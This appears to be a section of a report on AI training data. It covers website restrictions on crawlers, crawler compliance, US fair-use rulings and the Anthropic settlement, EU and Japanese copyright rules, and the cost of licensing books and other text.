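Blocking can also reduce a site's readership. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare's view that small sites must either allow AI training or become harder to find. This dilemma may be why GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and also the one they most often allow.

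### How much text sites have restricted

Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains from the public training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were among the domains that supplied the most tokens, and the other 10,000 were chosen at random. For each domain, they used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service dating from January 2016 to April 2024.

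| Restriction | Share of all tokens | Share of tokens from the largest sites |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, 2023 | about 1% | under 3% |
| robots.txt, April 2024 | 5–7% | 20–33% |
| Terms of service, April 2024 | 45–55% | not given |

Restrictions in robots.txt rose sharply after OpenAI and Google announced names that sites could list there to refuse AI training. News sites reacted most strongly. Among the largest sites, the restricted share of news text rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

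The figures for robots.txt overstate what any one developer lost, because the audit counted a site as restricted if it fully restricted at least one of the AI developers or web archives on the audit's list. Among the largest sites in C4, full restrictions covered 25.9% of tokens for OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% each for Anthropic's and Common Crawl's, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's.

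Epoch AI expected in 2024 that copyright restrictions would reduce the quality of training data more than its volume. The audit mostly supports this. Losing 7% of all text would bring the data shortage forward by only about a month if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, or by five months if they grow 18% a year. Losing much of the news would do more harm to a model's knowledge of current events. Longpre and colleagues also expect less of the text that remains open to come from news sites, forums and social media, and more from the websites of shops and organisations.

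The support is incomplete because the audit chose its largest sites by token count and did not measure how useful their text was for training. Terms of service are also a greater threat to volume. Most crawlers ignore them, but if courts enforced them and developers lost half of all web text, the shortage would arrive nine or ten months earlier at the faster growth rate and about four years earlier at the slower one.

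Developers keep the text they have already collected, so a block mainly stops them from collecting what the site publishes afterwards. Losing this newer text matters out of proportion to its small share of tokens, because later crawls are most useful for recent facts.

### Do crawlers obey?

The crawlers that collect training data for the largest developers appear to obey robots.txt most of the time. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites one study with a similar result and another that found only moderate compliance. Some of the violations in the second study came from programs impersonating known crawlers.

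*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that crawlers that fetch pages for AI search complied less as a website's instructions became stricter. The study compared each crawler's behaviour under each instruction with its behaviour when there were almost no restrictions. On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, AI search crawlers scored 0.90 when asked to wait 30 seconds between pages, 0.67 when asked to visit only one part of the site, and 0.35 when asked to stay away entirely.

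These results may be compatible, because a company can keep its training crawler away from a site while another of its programs opens the same page to answer a user's question. But a site owner who wants to keep text away from AI companies altogether cannot rely on robots.txt.

### What US courts have decided

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, which lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Rulings so far have depended heavily on the facts of each case.

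| Case | Material and product | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, for Claude | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not (June 2025) |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books, for Llama | Fair use, on the evidence the authors offered (June 2025) |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Legal summaries, for a search tool | Not fair use (September 2026) |
| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | News articles, for ChatGPT and other products | No ruling yet on fair use |

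The 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) describes how Anthropic got its books. The company first downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had led partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked a few large publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

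Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use because it served a very different purpose from reading them and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also allowed the scanning, since Anthropic had replaced each paper copy it owned with a digital one. But he did not allow the pirated library, because every pirated copy replaced a sale and buying the same book later did not excuse the earlier theft.

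The authors also argued that training would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this argument to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria took it much more seriously. According to the US Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, he considered such indirect competition "highly relevant" but found that the authors in that case had not supported the argument. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that his ruling covers only 13 authors, and that he expected such copying to be illegal in many other cases.

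The first federal appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos based on Westlaw's summaries of legal points. ROSS could have used the court opinions themselves, which are free. The judges held that ROSS copied the summaries because it was easier, and National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes them as saying that "ease is not a justification for copying".

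That ruling may have little effect on frontier models, because ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing opinions and the court distinguished it from systems that write new text. The court's reasoning about licences could matter more. It counted the loss of a developing market for training data as harm to Thomson Reuters, whereas Alsup held that copyright gives authors no right to such a market.

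Chhabria rejected the same kind of claim as circular. A developer owes no fee if training is fair use, so a court cannot use the missing fee to prove that training is unfair. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the decisions could be reconciled if lost licence fees matter only when the training does not serve a sufficiently new purpose.

### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before fees and costs. That is about four times the usual US legal minimum of $750 per infringed work.

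The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded, because many copies were duplicates and a book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and timely registration with the Copyright Office. It also gives Anthropic no licence for future use. Authors gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying and training, but they can still sue over its models' outputs and over anything it has done since 25 August 2025.

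A developer can therefore avoid paying a settlement like this one by buying the books it trains on, at least while Alsup's reasoning stands. But it came from a trial court, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

### The case over news articles

A ruling against OpenAI would affect many more companies. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a decision in early November and that their claims cover 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for the $750 minimum, the damages would be $8.1 billion, more than five times Anthropic's settlement. The number that qualify could be much lower, since a court may treat a whole newspaper issue as one work.

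OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training turns articles into something new and does not replace journalism. The US Justice Department supports them and told the court that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026).

The publishers' best evidence against OpenAI and Microsoft comes from the companies themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence* describes filings in which the head of ChatGPT calls OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* reports that Microsoft found click-through rates to two publishers' sites were 83–93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its search engine. Microsoft says its chief executive's testimony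 about substitution described broad changes in how people find information and is consistent with its defence.

The filings also claim that OpenAI staff found a way around the New York Times' paywall. That could matter even if the court finds that training is fair use, because Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic obtained its books and how it used them.

### Europe and Japan

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Copyright owners can opt out, except where research organisations copy for scientific research. For material published online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. A line in robots.txt can therefore have more legal weight in Europe than in the United States.

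The EU's AI Act builds on this rule. Since August 2025, companies that bring new general-purpose models to the European market have needed to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary requires companies to list the most heavily crawled web domains but not individual works, so an author may still be unable to tell whether a developer used a particular book.

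Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let companies copy works for data analysis without permission, even for profit, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, for example by copying a database that the owner sells for analysis instead of paying for it.

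A developer could train in Japan to benefit from this rule, but the AI Act's copyright duties are meant to apply to any model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. A company that wants to sell one model worldwide may therefore have to follow Europe's stricter rules.

### What a trillion tokens would cost

A book of 100,000 words contains about 133,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens would take 7.5 million books. The table compares three prices for them. The first is the assumed cost of buying and scanning a used copy. The second comes from the Anthropic settlement, which compensated authors for piracy and did not set a market price. The third is the reported price of a three-year AI licence that the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors in 2024, with half going to the author.

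| Price per book | 7.5 million books (1 trillion tokens) | 130 million books (17 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $150 million | $2.6 billion |
| $3,000 | $22.5 billion | $390 billion |
| $5,000 | $37.5 billion | $650 billion |

The last column uses Google's 2010 estimate of how many different books exist. Even if a developer could obtain them all, they would supply only about 4% of the 410 trillion tokens that the largest training run of 2028 might need. Books can improve a dataset's quality, but there are too few of them to end the shortage of text.

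At $3,000 a book, a trillion tokens (about 7.5 million books) would cost almost half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A leading developer could just about afford that for exceptionally good text, but getting permission would be harder. The settlement's administrator had to contact about 595,000 potential claimants for roughly 482,000 works. At the same ratio, a developer would have to contact about nine million people and companies for 7.5 million books, or fewer if the same publishers owned many of the books.

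Collective agreements could make this manageable. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works in the settlement and opted out 1,802, or less than 0.4%. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 a work. But Anthropic had already copied these books, so an author who refused the money would have had to sue. Authors might refuse more often if refusing could still keep their books out of a model.

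For the web as a whole, licence fees would become the tighter limit unless they were very low. Suppose a developer set aside $14 billion for licences, a tenth of the projected cost of a leading training system in 2028. Spread over 410 trillion tokens, that would pay about 6 cents for an average web page or $4.50 for a book. Few publishers would negotiate for such small sums, so broad licensing would need automatic payments like those Cloudflare is testing.

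Publishers can already sell access to their best material. David Buttle, who founded a licensing coalition for publishers, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have signed such deals. These agreements may cover the display of articles in chatbot answers as well as training, so their total value is not a clear measure of the price of training data. Longpre expects that academics would suffer most if courts made payment compulsory, because they cannot afford to pay as large companies can.

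### Experts and private records

Developers can also pay people to write new material. Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic could have hired staff writers to produce examples of good prose instead of copying books. At 10 cents a word, a trillion tokens would cost $75 billion, more than three times the settlement price for the same amount of book text. Paying experts therefore makes sense mainly for small, valuable datasets, such as worked solutions or tasks for reinforcement learning.

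Companies that run AI products already hold a very large private source of text. Nature reported in 2024 that OpenAI's systems generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 49 trillion tokens a year. Users write less than the models do, but if they typed one word for every ten they received, they would add about 5 trillion tokens a year at that level of use. Their corrections and follow-up questions would be especially useful because they show where an answer failed.

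People also put medical questions, business plans and other private matters into these conversations. Since 2025, Anthropic has let users of its consumer products choose whether it may train on their chats, and it excludes business customers' data by default. Other companies have different policies. Zoom's terms in 2024 barred training AI on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter trained on recordings and transcripts after removing identifying details. Meta used audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets.

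Recordings of people using software could help developers train agents for office work. A recording of an accountant correcting an invoice shows steps that don't appear in the finished invoice. It may also show a client's name and bank details, so the developer would need the employer's permission and a reliable way to remove private information. But removing too much could make the recording useless, because the agent has to see which figure was wrong and where the accountant found the right one.
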